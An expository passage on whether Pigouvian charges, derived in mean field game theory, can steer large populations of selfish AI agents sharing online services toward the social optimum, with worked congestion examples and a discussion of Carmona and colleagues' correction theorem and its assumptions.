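# Pigouvian charges for large populations of AI agents: can changing each agent's costs lead selfish optimisers to the social optimum?

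## What does a Pigouvian charge correct, and what would it mean for AI agents?

A Pigouvian charge, named after the Cambridge economist Arthur Cecil Pigou, makes whoever carries out an activity pay for the harm it does to others. In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), Pigou distinguished the return that an extra unit of resources brings to the person who invests it from the total return to everyone. The two differ when there is an externality, which is a cost or benefit to others that the actor's own objective leaves out. Factory smoke is the usual example. The charge equals the harm that one more unit of the activity does to others, so a factory owner who cares only about profit cuts back to the level that is best for everyone as a whole. If an activity helps others, the charge is negative and works as a subsidy.

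The same kind of charge might apply to AI agents, which are software systems that act for someone with little supervision. Many agents now use the same websites, networks and computing services, where each slows the others down. The theory of mean field games, the study of very large populations of decision-makers, includes a proof that a correctly set charge leads selfish agents to the outcome a planner would choose for them. The proof assumes certain conditions, and whether deployed AI agents meet them is largely an empirical question.

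### Pigou's two roads

The standard illustration comes from Pigou himself. Two roads lead from A to D, and drivers spread out until driving a cart is equally troublesome on either. Moving a few carts off the crowded road might greatly help the drivers who stay on it while barely inconveniencing those on the other. A well-chosen tax on the crowded road could therefore improve on the drivers' own choices. *Pigou, Knight, Diminishing Returns, and Optimal Pigouvian Congestion Tolls* (McDonald, 2013) shows that Pigou meant the passage as an example of an industry with rising costs, not of externalities. The economist Frank Knight replied in 1924 that a private owner of the crowded road would charge the right price anyway. Pigou dropped the example from the second edition of his book, and transport economists revived it in the 1950s as the basis for congestion tolls.

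Modern textbooks add numbers to the two-road example, as *Routing Games* (Roughgarden, 2007) does. One road always takes an hour. The other takes *x* hours, where *x* is the fraction of all drivers using it. There are so many drivers that no single one affects *x*.

A selfish driver takes the second road whenever *x* is below 1, because it is then faster. So all of them take it, *x* rises to 1, and everyone spends an hour. This is a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no agent can lower its own cost by changing its behaviour alone. A planner could instead split the traffic to minimise the social cost, meaning the average over all drivers, which is *x*·*x* + (1 − *x*)·1. The social optimum is at *x* = 1/2, where half the drivers spend an hour and half spend thirty minutes, for an average of 0.75 hours. Selfish drivers would not keep to this split, because any driver on the one-hour road could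 save half an hour by switching.

The price of anarchy is the social cost of the worst Nash equilibrium divided by that of the social optimum, here 1/0.75 = 4/3. Roughgarden and Tardos proved in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?* (2001) that no road network does worse than 4/3 if delay on every road rises linearly with traffic. Without linear delays, the ratio can be much higher. If the delay on the second road is *x* to the tenth power, so that it stays fast until it is nearly full, selfish drivers still all take it and spend an hour. A planner would send about 79% of them that way and reduce the average to 0.28 hours, which makes the ratio about 3.5. The ratio grows without limit as the power increases.

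A selfish driver ignores the delay they cause to the people already on the road. One more unit of traffic on the second road slows each of the *x* drivers there by one unit, so the harm to others is *x*. With a toll of *x*, the delay and toll on that road add up to *x* + *x* = 2*x*, compared with 1 on the other road. Traffic settles where these are equal, at *x* = 1/2, which is the planner's split. A fixed toll of 1/2 produces the same split, and *Topology-Aware Congestion Pricing* (2026) defines the Pigouvian toll in that form, as the optimal traffic on a road multiplied by the rate at which delay rises there.

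At first, this leaves every driver exactly as badly off as before, because those on the tolled road spend half an hour and pay the equivalent of another half, while those on the other road spend an hour. The gain is the toll revenue, which averages 1/4 per driver, and drivers benefit from it only if somebody returns the money or spends it on them. Social cost excludes the charges because they are transfers, which move money between people without using up anyone's time.

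Knight's reply also holds in this example. Suppose a private owner charges *p* for the second road. Drivers join until *x* + *p* = 1, so the owner collects (1 − *x*)·*x*, which is largest at *x* = 1/2. The most profitable toll is therefore 1/2, the same as the Pigouvian toll. This is relevant to AI agents because most of the services they load have owners, but the result depends on drivers having a toll-free alternative with a fixed cost.

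### Very many agents

A mean field game is a game with so many similar agents that each responds only to the distribution of the others' behaviour and cannot change that distribution alone. Because tracking a million agents individually is impractical, we model one representative agent and treat the crowd's behaviour as given. To find an equilibrium, we guess how the crowd behaves, work out the agent's best reply, and check whether the crowd would behave as guessed if everyone replied that way. In mean field control, a single planner instead picks one rule of behaviour for everybody to minimise social cost. The two problems differ only in that the planner accounts for how changing the rule changes the crowd, while the individual agent rightly takes the crowd as fixed.

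In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) models Pigou's roads both as a mean field game, where everyone's cost is 1, and as mean field control, where the average cost is 0.75. Carmona, Graves and Tan (2018), in *Price of Anarchy for Mean Field Games*, had extended the price of anarchy to this setting, defining it as the cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the cost a central planner achieves. In *From Nash Equilibrium to Social Optimum and vice versa*, Carmona, Dayanıklı and colleagues (2023) change the costs that individual players face, leave the players selfish, and ask when the resulting equilibrium exactly reproduces the planner's behaviour.

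### A worked example: how hard to use a shared service

Roads offer each driver only two choices. A case closer to software has many agents sharing one online service, each choosing how heavily to use it. Call an agent's own use *a* and the average use across the population *m*. The agent's requests are worth *a* − *a*²/2 to it: the first ones are the most valuable, and past *a* = 1 further requests bring no benefit. The service slows as average use rises, and every request has to wait, so delay costs the agent *a*·*m*. Its net gain is

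*a* − *a*²/2 − *a*·*m*.

Taking *m* as given, each agent does best at *a* = 1 − *m*. Since all agents are alike, they all choose *a* = *m* = 1/2, and each nets 1/8. A planner who sets everyone's use at once knows that *m* will equal *a*, so the planner maximises *a* − (3/2)*a*² and picks *a* = 1/3. Each agent then nets 1/6.

| Situation | Agent's own use | Average use | Agent's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
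| Selfish equilibrium | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| Social optimum | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| One agent defects from the optimum | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/9 |

The last row shows why selfish agents would not stay at the optimum even if they all started there. When everyone else uses the service lightly, it is fast, and an agent can gain another 1/18 by doubling its use. Carmona and colleagues call this incentive the Price of Instability. The optimum is better than the equilibrium by a factor of 4/3, as it is on the roads, but the match is a coincidence. If delay were twice as harmful, the factor would be 9/5.

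Suppose one of *n* agents raises its use by a small amount *d*. The average rises by *d*/*n*, which delays that agent by an extra *a*·*d*/*n*, a negligible amount among ten thousand agents. Each of the other *n* − 1 agents suffers a similarly small delay, so their losses add up to about *m*·*d*. A larger population spreads this harm over more agents but does not change the total. A purely selfish agent makes no mistake in ignoring the harm to others, and would still ignore it if it were more intelligent. Only a change in what the agent pays will alter its choice, and the sum above suggests a charge of *m* per unit of use.

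In this case, a profit-seeking owner with no rival service would charge 1/2 per unit, more than the Pigouvian charge of 1/3 at the optimum, and use would fall to 1/4. Each agent's net gain, excluding payments, would then be 5/32, which is more than in the unpriced equilibrium but slightly less than at the optimum.

### AI agents and the services they load

Hadfield and Koh's *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) describes AI agents as systems that take a general instruction, then form and carry out complex plans on their own, including plans to buy, sell and contract. Most current agents run on a large language model, a neural network that developers first train to predict text and then adjust in several more rounds of training. Codex, which OpenAI released in May 2025, is an early agent that takes on multi-step software engineering tasks.

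Programming agents already put a visible load on GitHub, a shared service where a large part of the world's programmers store their code. GitHub handled about 1 billion commits (saved changes to code) in all of 2025 and 275 million in a single week of 2026, according to *GitHub，被AI 打穿了* (宇航猿, 2026), a Chinese report whose title means roughly "GitHub, broken through by AI". GitHub had at least eight major outages in the first three months of 2026. Each had its own immediate cause; the one on 9 February began when engineers shortened a cache's refresh interval from twelve hours to two. GitHub's chief technology officer, Vlad Fedorov, attributed the outages to fast-growing load, services so tightly coupled that local faults spread, and too little protection against clients that behave abnormally.

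In August, Campbell (2026), in *GitHub says commits have doubled in the last four months*, reported that commits had doubled again. An outage of almost eight hours that month began with network saturation at a new peak in traffic. *Tough days at GitHub, a continuing series* (Hochstein, 2026) quotes GitHub's account, in which a misconfigured scaling rule also contributed. The commit totals combine people's and agents' activity, so they are a better measure of total activity than of any one group's share of the harm.

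GitHub's troubles also suggest that the worked example, where delay rises in a straight line, is too mild. A real service performs well until it nears capacity and then deteriorates quickly because, in the words of The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, "queues deepen" and "retries amplify traffic". Its delay is closer to that of the road where travel time grows with the tenth power of traffic than the road where it grows in proportion to traffic, and selfish use wastes far more time on the tenth-power road.

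In a second case, *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) models groups of small connected devices, each running an AI agent, that compete for a resource of limited capacity. Each agent decides at every step whether to try for access, without knowing the capacity or how many other agents there are. Whether more sophisticated agents improved or worsened the collective result depended only on the ratio of capacity to population. So, at least when the resource is scarce, making agents more sophisticated does not replace the need for better incentives.

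### Where a cost can enter

A human driver meets a toll at the toll booth. For an AI agent there are three places where somebody could put the cost.

The earliest place to apply the charge is the training reward. In reinforcement learning, a developer scores a system's behaviour and adjusts the system towards behaviour that scores well. The developer can subtract the charge from the score, so that heavy use of a shared service lowers it. Garrido-Merchán treats a Pigouvian toll this way, as a change to the reward that moves the equilibrium. The trained agent then takes the charge into account wherever it is used. But the charge depends on how crowded the service is, so training has to include other users, and an agent trained at one level of load may hold back too much or too little at another. Hadfield and Koh raise a more basic difficulty by comparing a reward to a contract between a principal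 and an agent, since contracts are never complete.

Instructions are much easier to change. Most deployed agents receive a system prompt, which is standing text from the company that runs them and is normally hidden from the user, followed by the user's request. Either can state that each call to a service imposes a given cost on others and that the agent should weigh this cost against the benefit. A company could update the figure every minute. But nothing happens to the agent if it ignores the figure, so the effect of the charge depends on how the underlying model treats a cost that is only stated in its instructions.

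The charge can also come from the environment, as a road toll does. A service can bill for every request, and a government can tax what agents consume. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) lists taxes on data centres' electricity, on the carbon emissions of AI development and on each company's computation, along with a "token tax" on the units of text that AI companies sell to users. These charges are paid in real money, which an agent doesn't have, so the bill goes to its owner or developer. It changes the agent's choices only if that party passes it on through a budget, an instruction or a new round of training. A tax on a data centre's electricity may well lead the company to buy more efficient chips and leave the agent's request rate unchanged. A charge from the environment therefore usually needs one of the other two routes to affect the agent's behaviour.

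### What has to hold

The designer is whoever sets the charge, whether a developer, a platform or a government. For the charge to bring selfish AI agents to the social optimum, several conditions must all hold.

To set the charge, the designer has to know how much harm each additional unit of use causes. In the worked example, the harm is *m* per unit only because the example stipulates how delay arises. For GitHub, the designer would need to know how much one more commit slows everybody else, which is near zero on a quiet night and very large at a traffic peak. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that if the estimate is too low, part of the externality stays unpriced. Delay is also easier to measure than harms such as a slow loss of trust in what agents publish.

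A charge also works only if the agents respond to it. Economists can usually assume that a firm will try to avoid a higher cost. Hadfield and Koh write that with AI agents "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing", and cite work disputing that language models have stable preferences at all. A charge changes an optimiser's behaviour by changing its objective, so it may have no effect if the agent's real objective is something else.

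The agents must also be small and independent. Garrido-Merchán reports that when *n* agents play an equilibrium computed for an infinite population, the error is proportional to 1/√*n*. That factor is 0.01 for ten thousand agents and 0.32 for ten, and it is multiplied by a constant that depends on the problem. The device study above takes 3 to 15 agents as typical of real deployments, which is too few for the approximation to guarantee much. Charging a few large players as if each were negligible can even do harm. *Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games* (2019) shows that if each driver noticeably affects congestion, the toll that works perfectly for a continuum of drivers can make the worst equilibrium worse than it would be with no toll. A company that runs a million agents with one objective may count as one large player.

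A separate worry is that agents built on the same model tend to think alike, so their choices may not be independent. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, put 50 agents running on one GPT model on two identical roads, where travel takes 60 minutes if the traffic splits evenly. An even split is both the equilibrium and the optimum, so the price of anarchy is 1, meaning that selfishness does no harm. A daily message named the emptier road and warned that others would probably switch to it. About 96% of the agents then took the other road, round after round, and the average trip took 95 minutes. With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, any of the 47 could have cut its trip from 95 minutes to 26 by switching alone, so this was not a Nash equilibrium. A toll would only have increased a saving that the agents were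 already passing up. Agents from two other model families also tended to avoid the emptier road, but they did not get stuck on one road.

Finally, the population has to settle at the good equilibrium. This is less of a problem when each driver has a negligible effect on traffic, because Roughgarden proves that all equilibria of such a routing game then have the same cost. With only a few players, the costs can differ widely. One of Roughgarden's examples has four players and two equilibria, with total costs of 4 and 10. Even a unique equilibrium may be hard to reach. If every agent in the request-rate example responded only to yesterday's average, a day of use at 0.3 would lead to a day at 0.7, then 0.3 again, indefinitely. Ezaki and colleagues saw almost exactly this when they gave their agents no daily message. Nearly all the agents changed roads each round, the crowd moved back and forth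 between the roads, and the average trip took 96 minutes.

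## How is the correcting charge derived in a mean field game?

For the shared online service, we found the charge by adding up the small delays that one extra request causes everyone else. The sum came to *m* per request, where *m* is average use. That calculation assumed a simple formula for delay and agents that choose only once. *From Nash Equilibrium to Social Optimum and Back* (Carmona, Dayanıklı and colleagues, June 2026; preprint December 2023) derives the charge for a much wider class of games, in which agents adjust their behaviour over time, random events disturb them, and the harm may depend on the whole distribution of the population, not only its average.

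### One cost, two minimisation problems

Each agent has a state *x*, which describes where it stands at a given moment: how many requests an hour it is sending, for instance. The agent chooses the rate α at which its state changes, and random noise pushes the state about as well. At every moment between time 0 and a fixed end time *T*, the agent pays

½α² + f₀(*x*, μ).

The term ½α² is the cost of changing, so abrupt changes cost more than gradual ones. The term f₀(*x*, μ) is the cost of being in state *x* when the population's states have the distribution μ. At time *T* the agent pays a final cost g(*x*, μ). J(α; μ) is the expected total cost of an agent that follows the rule α while the population's distribution follows the path μ.

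At equilibrium, the rule α minimises J(α; μ) with the path μ held fixed, and μ is the path the population takes when every agent follows α. This is the game's fixed-point condition.

The planner's rule moves the whole crowd, so the planner instead minimises J(α; μ^α), where μ^α is the path that α produces. Because the planner could choose the equilibrium rule, its lowest cost is never higher than the equilibrium cost.

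### The planner's extra term

To compare the two solutions, Carmona and colleagues use Pontryagin's maximum principle, a standard tool of optimal control theory. It assigns each agent a shadow price Y, which is how much the agent's expected future cost would rise if its state were slightly higher now. Moving at rate α has a marginal cost of α, so the best choice is α = −Y. The agent therefore lowers its state when a higher state would increase its future cost, and raises it when a higher state would reduce that cost. The shadow price equals the expected sum of all future marginal costs of a higher state.

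All of this is the same for a selfish agent and for the planner. Only the marginal cost differs. For a selfish agent it is

∂f₀/∂*x*(*x*, μ),

the effect of the agent's state on its own cost. For the planner it is

∂f₀/∂*x*(*x*, μ) + E[∂f₀/∂μ(X̃, μ)(*x*)].

Here X̃ is the state of another agent, drawn at random from the population. The derivative ∂f₀/∂μ(X̃, μ)(*x*) is how much that agent's cost changes when the agents at *x* are shifted slightly, and E averages this effect over the population. The extra term is therefore the effect of an agent's state on everyone else's cost. The final cost g gains an extra term of the same kind.

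In the request-rate example, an agent's cost is *a*²/2 − *a* + *a*·*m*, the negative of its net gain, where *a* is its own use and *m* is average use. Its marginal cost, with *m* held fixed, is *a* − 1 + *m*. If average use rises by one unit, another agent that makes ã requests loses ã, which averages *m* over the population. The planner adds this loss, so its marginal cost is *a* − 1 + 2*m*. Setting each marginal cost to zero with *a* = *m* gives a use of 1/2 for selfish agents and 1/3 for the planner, as before.

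### The corrected cost

The remedy is to put the missing term into the agent's own cost. Carmona and colleagues replace f₀ with

f_λ(*x*, μ) = f₀(*x*, μ) + λ · E[δf₀/δm(X̃, μ)(*x*)]

and correct g in the same way. The correction strength λ runs from 0, which leaves the game as it was, to 1, which applies the full charge.

The symbol δf₀/δm is a functional derivative, a derivative with respect to a whole distribution. (The "m" is part of the notation and doesn't refer to average use.) Suppose we replace a small fraction ε of the population with agents in state *x*. The cost of an agent in state X̃ then changes by about ε times δf₀/δm(X̃, μ)(*x*). A single agent is a fraction 1/*n* of a population of *n*, so being at *x* changes each other agent's cost by about 1/*n* times the derivative. There are about *n* others, so the total harm is the average of the derivative over the population, which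 is the expectation in the formula.

This definition determines the charge only up to a constant, because adding the same amount in every state changes nobody's choice. Carmona and colleagues pick the constant that makes the derivative average to zero over the population. In the request-rate example, an agent then pays *m*·(*a* − *m*) instead of *m*·*a*, so agents with above-average use in effect pay those with below-average use. This is equivalent to charging *m* per request and sharing the revenue equally.

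### Why the corrected equilibrium is the planner's solution

Carmona and colleagues compare two systems of equations to prove that, at λ = 1, the corrected game has the same solution as the planner's problem with the original costs.

Start with selfish agents who face the corrected cost. Pontryagin's principle applies to them just as before, except that their marginal cost is now the slope of f_λ in *x*:

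∂f₀/∂*x*(*x*, μ) + λ · E[∂/∂*x* δf₀/δm(X̃, μ)(*x*)].

The functional derivative measures the effect of placing an agent at *x*. Its slope in *x*, ∂f₀/∂μ(X̃, μ)(*x*), therefore measures the effect of moving an agent from *x* to a neighbouring state. So at λ = 1 the selfish agent's marginal cost equals the planner's, and because the two systems differed only in this cost, they are now identical.

The planner's optimum and any equilibrium of the corrected game both solve this system. The theorem assumes that the system has only one solution, so any equilibrium must be the planner's optimum.

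It remains to show that the planner's optimum is an equilibrium. A first-order condition can hold at a maximum of an agent's cost as well as at a minimum, so meeting it does not prove that the agent is minimising its cost. Carmona and colleagues rule out this problem if the corrected costs are convex in the agent's own state (with a mild bound on how they behave when the state is large), or if their slopes are bounded and there is some noise. An agent that faces a fixed crowd then has exactly one best reply, and the equations identify it.

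The agents remain selfish and still take the crowd as given. The designer only has to know what to charge in each state and does not have to give the agents instructions.

### The request-rate example at three strengths

With a charge of λ*m* per request, an agent's net gain after paying is

*a* − *a*²/2 − *a*·*m* − λ*m*·*a*.

Taking *m* as given, the agent does best at *a* = 1 − (1 + λ)*m*. All agents are alike, so *a* = *m*, and use settles at 1/(2 + λ). The last column leaves out the charge.

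| Correction strength λ | Charge per request | Use | Net gain per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 1/2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.1667 |

Charging half the correction achieves 84% of the possible improvement. The shortfall from the optimum is (3/2)·(*m* − 1/3)², so a small error in use reduces the gain very little. Doubling the correction (λ = 2) reproduces the profit-seeking owner's price, but each agent's net gain of about 0.156 is still well above the uncharged 0.125. A designer with only a rough estimate of the harm may still do a lot of good, at least where delay rises as gently as it does here.

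### The corrected game has a potential

A potential game has a single function of the population's behaviour, called the potential, that reflects every agent's incentives. If an agent can lower its own cost by a small change in behaviour, that change also lowers the potential in proportion. Selfish agents therefore lower the potential as they reduce their own costs.

At λ = 1 the corrected game is a potential game whose potential is social cost. *On the (in)efficiency of MFG equilibria* (Cardaliaguet and Rainer, 2018) shows this with a version of the product rule. Suppose a small group of agents moves to state *x*. Average cost changes because the movers now incur f₀(*x*, μ) and because everyone else's cost shifts by an average of E[δf₀/δm(X̃, μ)(*x*)] per unit of population moved. Up to a constant, these two terms add to f₁(*x*, μ), the fully corrected cost. An agent that compares corrected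 costs between states is therefore comparing the effects of its move on social cost.

The uncorrected request-rate example also has a potential, but it differs from social cost. When every agent makes *m* requests, social cost per agent is (3/2)*m*² − *m*, whereas selfish agents behave as if they were jointly minimising *m*² − *m*. This potential omits *m*²/2, which is half the delay that requests cause. A charge of strength λ changes the potential to (1 + λ/2)*m*² − *m*, which has its minimum at *m* = 1/(2 + λ) and equals social cost when λ = 1.

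*Connections between Mean-Field Game and Social Welfare Optimization* (2017) describes mean field equilibria as inefficient in general when the game lacks a potential. But having a potential does not guarantee efficiency, as the request-rate example shows. Efficiency depends on whether the potential is social cost. Even then, if social cost has more than one local minimum, a population that keeps reducing it could stop at one that is not the social optimum.

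### Charging part of the harm

Carmona and colleagues also give partial charges a second interpretation. Imagine that each agent minimises

(1 − λ)·J(α; μ) + λ·J(α; μ^α),

a blend of the selfish objective and the planner's. They call this a λ-interpolated mean field game. They show that its equilibrium satisfies the same equations as that of the game in which selfish agents pay a fraction λ of the charge. So a selfish agent that pays for half the harm and an agent that gives half its weight to the planner's objective satisfy the same conditions for optimal behaviour.

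A designer will often want to raise the charge gradually and to know whether each increase helps. Carmona and colleagues prove that social cost never rises with λ if the costs satisfy the Lasry–Lions monotonicity condition. Roughly, this condition means that crowding raises costs. When the population shifts from one distribution to another, costs rise on average in the places that gained agents relative to the places that lost them. The request-rate example meets the condition because, when average use goes from *m* to *m*′, the quantity that must not be negative is (*m*′ − *m*)².

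The proof compares the equilibria at two strengths, λ and a larger λ′. At each equilibrium, the agents' rule is a best reply to the crowd, so it does at least as well as the rule from the other equilibrium would. This gives two inequalities. Multiplying the λ inequality by (1 − λ′) and the λ′ inequality by (1 − λ) gives the selfish parts of the cost the same weight. When the inequalities are added, the monotonicity condition fixes the sign of the sum of these selfish parts, so social cost at λ′ is no higher than at λ. If crowding is strictly unpleasant, social cost strictly falls as long as λ′ is below 1.

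Behaviour can still change abruptly as the cost falls. Carmona and colleagues rule this out for a different kind of interaction, in which the cost to an agent in state *x* is the average of φ(*x* − *y*) over the states *y* of the others. Here φ is convex and symmetric, so agents dislike being far apart. The correction then equals the original interaction cost, and f_λ is (1 + λ)·f₀. There is exactly one equilibrium for each λ, and the change in agents' states is at most a constant times the change in λ, so a small change in the charge cannot cause a large jump in behaviour.

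They add that the same holds under three more general conditions: average cost is convex, each agent's cost is convex in its own state, and agents' own marginal costs rise on average when the population's states rise. The request-rate cost meets all three. A designer can also get the same result by adding a large enough multiple of *x*² to every agent's cost, though this changes the problem the planner is solving.

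If φ is the square of the distance, agents are drawn to crowds instead of avoiding them, so the Lasry–Lions condition fails. Social cost still falls as λ rises to 1. The charged population behaves as if it were minimising its movement cost plus (1 + λ)/2 times its interaction cost, and social cost is the same sum with a weight of 1 on the interaction cost. Raising λ to 1 brings the first weight up to 1, so the population gets steadily closer to minimising social cost.

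One of the preprint's own examples shows how a charge works over time. Agents start at state 1 and pay ½(*x*² + α²) at every moment, so they would like to drift towards zero. At the end they pay half the squared distance between their own state and a fraction *q* of the population's average state. Setting *q* = 1/2 and *T* = 1 in the closed-form solution gives:

| Correction strength λ | Average final state | Social cost (without the constant noise term) |
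|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.469 | 0.4293 |
| 1/2 | 0.504 | 0.4262 |
| 1 | 0.544 | 0.4249 |

Here the correction is a subsidy. An agent that finishes further from zero pulls the average up, which moves everyone else's target closer to where they already are. The designer pays the subsidy only at time *T*, but the agents drift more slowly from the start because the shadow price includes all later costs. The total improvement is only about 1%, so even an exactly correct charge may be hardly worth implementing.

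### Matching the planner's cost is not enough

A weaker goal is for agents to have the same cost as under the planner, even if they act differently. Carmona and colleagues modify f₀ in a different way to achieve this. At the resulting equilibrium, an agent's expected remaining cost is the same as under the planner for every state *x* and time *t*, not just on average at the start.

The agents' behaviour, however, generally differs from the planner's. If the planner's solution is unique, any other behaviour has a higher cost under the original f₀ and g. The equality of costs therefore depends on counting the designer's adjustment as part of the agents' cost. The construction is also hard to use because its formula contains derivatives of the planner's value function, so the designer would need to solve the planner's problem first.

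In the request-rate example, the designer could match the planner's value even more simply. Selfish agents net 1/8 each and planned agents net 1/6, so paying every agent 1/24 would close the gap. Use would stay at 1/2, leaving the service as congested as before, and the money would have to come from outside. Carmona and colleagues make a similar point with an extreme case. They set f₀ to zero and make the final cost a constant equal to the planner's optimum, so each agent does nothing and still incurs the optimal cost.

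For a shared service that is near capacity, it is behaviour that has to change, so the correction f_λ is the relevant one.

### What the proof assumes

All agents share the same cost functions and the same law of motion, though they may be in different states and experience different random shocks. They affect one another only through the distribution of states, so it makes no difference which agent is in a given state.

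The designer needs a formula for the cost f₀ and for its derivative with respect to the distribution, and that derivative must not change too abruptly. A service that slows down gradually can meet this condition, but one that starts rejecting requests at a hard limit has a jump in its cost, where the derivative does not exist.

Convexity ensures that the planner's equations have a single solution. Carmona and colleagues use a version based on moving every agent in a straight line from one arrangement of the population to another. At each point on the way, the average cost must be no higher than the corresponding weighted average of the costs at the two ends. They acknowledge that a single solution is "a very strong assumption". In one of their examples, the planner has a unique optimum but the equations have several solutions, because the cost has several flat points as a function of the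 population's average. Some equilibria of the corrected game could then be bad.

The proof requires that each agent has a negligible effect on the distribution, that its noise is independent of the others', and that every agent faces the charge. If only *n* agents share the service, each already bears a fraction 1/*n* of the delay it causes, so the right charge is (1 − 1/*n*)·*m*. With ten agents, this is 0.30 at the optimum. If the designer charges the full 0.333, use falls to about 0.317 instead of the optimal 0.333. The loss is tiny in this case, but it grows as the number of agents falls.

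The model also makes some less important simplifications. The cost of changing state is exactly quadratic, and agents affect each other through their states, not through how fast they change them. Carmona and colleagues say many of their ideas extend to more complex models.

### How much a missing charge costs

The size of the correction also indicates how inefficient a population is without it. Cardaliaguet and Rainer prove that an equilibrium can be efficient only if an agent's average effect on others is the same in every state. The charge would then be flat and could not change anyone's behaviour. They find that costs have this property for every starting distribution only if they take a very specific form, which is rare in practice.

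When the condition fails, Cardaliaguet and Rainer bound the gap between the equilibrium cost and the planner's cost. Let S be the squared size of the correction, summed over all states and times along the equilibrium. The gap is at least a constant times S² and, under additional convexity assumptions, at most another constant times √S. A small uncharged externality therefore means a small loss. The constants depend on the details of the game, so the result gives no universal figure like the 4/3 for roads with linear delays. They bound the difference rather than the ratio because they consider the ratio not very meaningful in their setting.

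For exact numbers we need simpler games. In their 2018 paper on the price of anarchy, Carmona and colleagues solve games in which the motion is linear and the costs are quadratic. They find that

equilibrium cost − planner's cost = ½·K·∫ (D(*t*)·x̄(*t*))² d*t*,

where the integral runs over the whole period. Here x̄(*t*) is the population's average state at equilibrium, and D(*t*) is the difference, suitably scaled, between how strongly selfish agents and planned agents steer against that average. K is larger when effort moves the average further or costs less. The spread of agents around the average contributes the same amount to both costs, so the entire loss comes from how the population handles its average. If that average starts at zero, the price of anarchy is 1.

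As the penalty for effort becomes extremely large, the price of anarchy approaches 1, because even the planner can barely move anyone. Suppose instead that an agent's effort has almost no effect on its own state but still helps to move everyone's. Selfish agents then do almost nothing, while the planner would have them all work, and the price of anarchy stays above 1 however small the private effect becomes. But if collective effort is powerful enough, the price of anarchy returns to 1, because even the small efforts of selfish agents can steer the average.

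### Agents that differ, and an earlier tax formula

Assuming that agents are identical is convenient, but it is unnecessary for some kinds of difference. Blanchet and Carlier (2012), in *Optimal Transport and Cournot-Nash Equilibria*, had already proposed a corrective tax for a continuum of agents of different types. In one of their examples, a population chooses holiday destinations. An agent of type *x* that picks destination *y* has a private travel cost c(*x*, *y*) and a congestion cost f(ν(*y*)), where ν(*y*) is the density of visitors at *y*. It also has a cost for being far from other people, which is the average of φ(*y*, *z*) over the destinations *z* that others choose. Everyone chooses once, so the game is static.

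Blanchet and Carlier show that the equilibrium minimises a function that resembles social cost but undercounts the interactions, including exactly half of the φ term. This is the same discrepancy as in the request-rate example. In one numerical case they compute a price of anarchy of about 1.8. Their tax to close the gap is

f(ν(*y*))·ν(*y*) − F(ν(*y*)) + ∫ φ(*y*, *z*) dν(*z*),

where F is the integral of f.

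The φ term agrees with the mean field correction, but the congestion term in the 2012 preprint looks like a mistake. The printed term, f·ν − F, is the difference between the functions that the planner and the selfish population minimise. A tax has to equal the difference between their derivatives, which is ν·f′(ν), the density multiplied by the rate at which congestion rises with density. In Pigou's road example, where the delay on the second road is *x*, the printed term gives a toll of *x*²/2. About 73% of traffic then takes that road, and the average trip takes 0.80 hours. The toll ν·f′(ν) = *x* gives the planner's solution of 50% and 0.75 hours.

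With this repair, the tax depends on the destination and the distribution of visitors, but not on the payer's type. To see why, suppose the first requests in the request-rate example are worth 1.2 each to half the agents and 0.8 to the other half, instead of 1 to all of them. The harm from one more request is still *m*, whoever makes it, so a charge of *m* still produces the planner's solution.

| | Use, no charge | Use, charged | Net gain, no charge | Net gain, charged, revenue shared equally |
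|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users (1.2) | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.245 | 0.253 |
| Light users (0.8) | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.045 | 0.120 |

Both groups gain once the designer returns the revenue, and the light users gain far more. Without the refund, both would be worse off than with no charge, at 0.142 and 0.009. The result depends on every request causing the same harm. If some agents' requests slowed the service more than others', a single price would be wrong for all of them.

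Much less is known about populations that are finite and mixed. *On Social Optima of Non-Cooperative Mean Field Games* (Li, Zhang and Zhao, 2016) studies a finite number of agents who each have their own private cost and law of motion, and who affect one another through the average state. It proves that if the interaction cost rises with the average, any mean field equilibrium also solves a convex welfare problem. This makes the equilibrium easier to compute, but not efficient in the usual sense. The welfare problem adds the agents' private costs to a system-wide cost of the average state, which need not equal the agents' actual delay cost. In the request-rate example, the system-wide cost would have to be *m*²/2 per agent, while the true delay cost is *m*².

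The infinite model is better supported as an approximation when the agents are identical. Cardaliaguet and Rainer cite a proof that the lowest average cost a planner can achieve with *N* agents converges to the mean field value as *N* grows. Carmona and colleagues describe a finite version of the partially charged game, with *N* groups of *N* agents each. Every group follows a common rule and gives weight λ to its effect on its own members. In the preprint, they conjecture but do not prove that the mean field solution is nearly an equilibrium of this game when *N* is large.

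## Does the right charge guarantee the right equilibrium?

A correct charge makes the social optimum an equilibrium, but other equilibria can remain, some of them much worse. Whether they do depends largely on how marginal harm, the harm done by one more unit of use, changes as use grows. In the request-rate example, marginal harm rises with use, and there is only one equilibrium at each correction strength. When marginal harm falls with use, a worse equilibrium can exist because the charge is highest when few agents use the resource. The charge can then keep all of them away, even though it would be small if they all used the resource.

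### Two equilibria under one charge

Babaioff, Mundel and Nisan (2021), in *Beyond Pigouvian Taxes*, study a resource that each agent either uses or does without. When a fraction *x* of the population uses it, everyone suffers a harm l(*x*), including those who abstain. Abstaining has its own cost, which differs between agents. Line the agents up from the one who would lose most by abstaining to the one who would lose least, and let α(*q*) be the cost to the agent at position *q*. Social cost is the harm plus the abstainers' losses:

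l(*x*) + ∫ₓ¹ α(*q*) d*q*.

An agent suffers l(*x*) whatever it chooses, so it uses the resource if the charge is below its own cost of abstaining. With no charge, everyone uses it. The Pigouvian charge is the marginal harm l′(*x*). If l′ rises with use, the charge meets α, the falling curve of abstention costs, only once. That point is the optimum, because each additional user gains more than the harm it adds until use reaches that point, and less after that.

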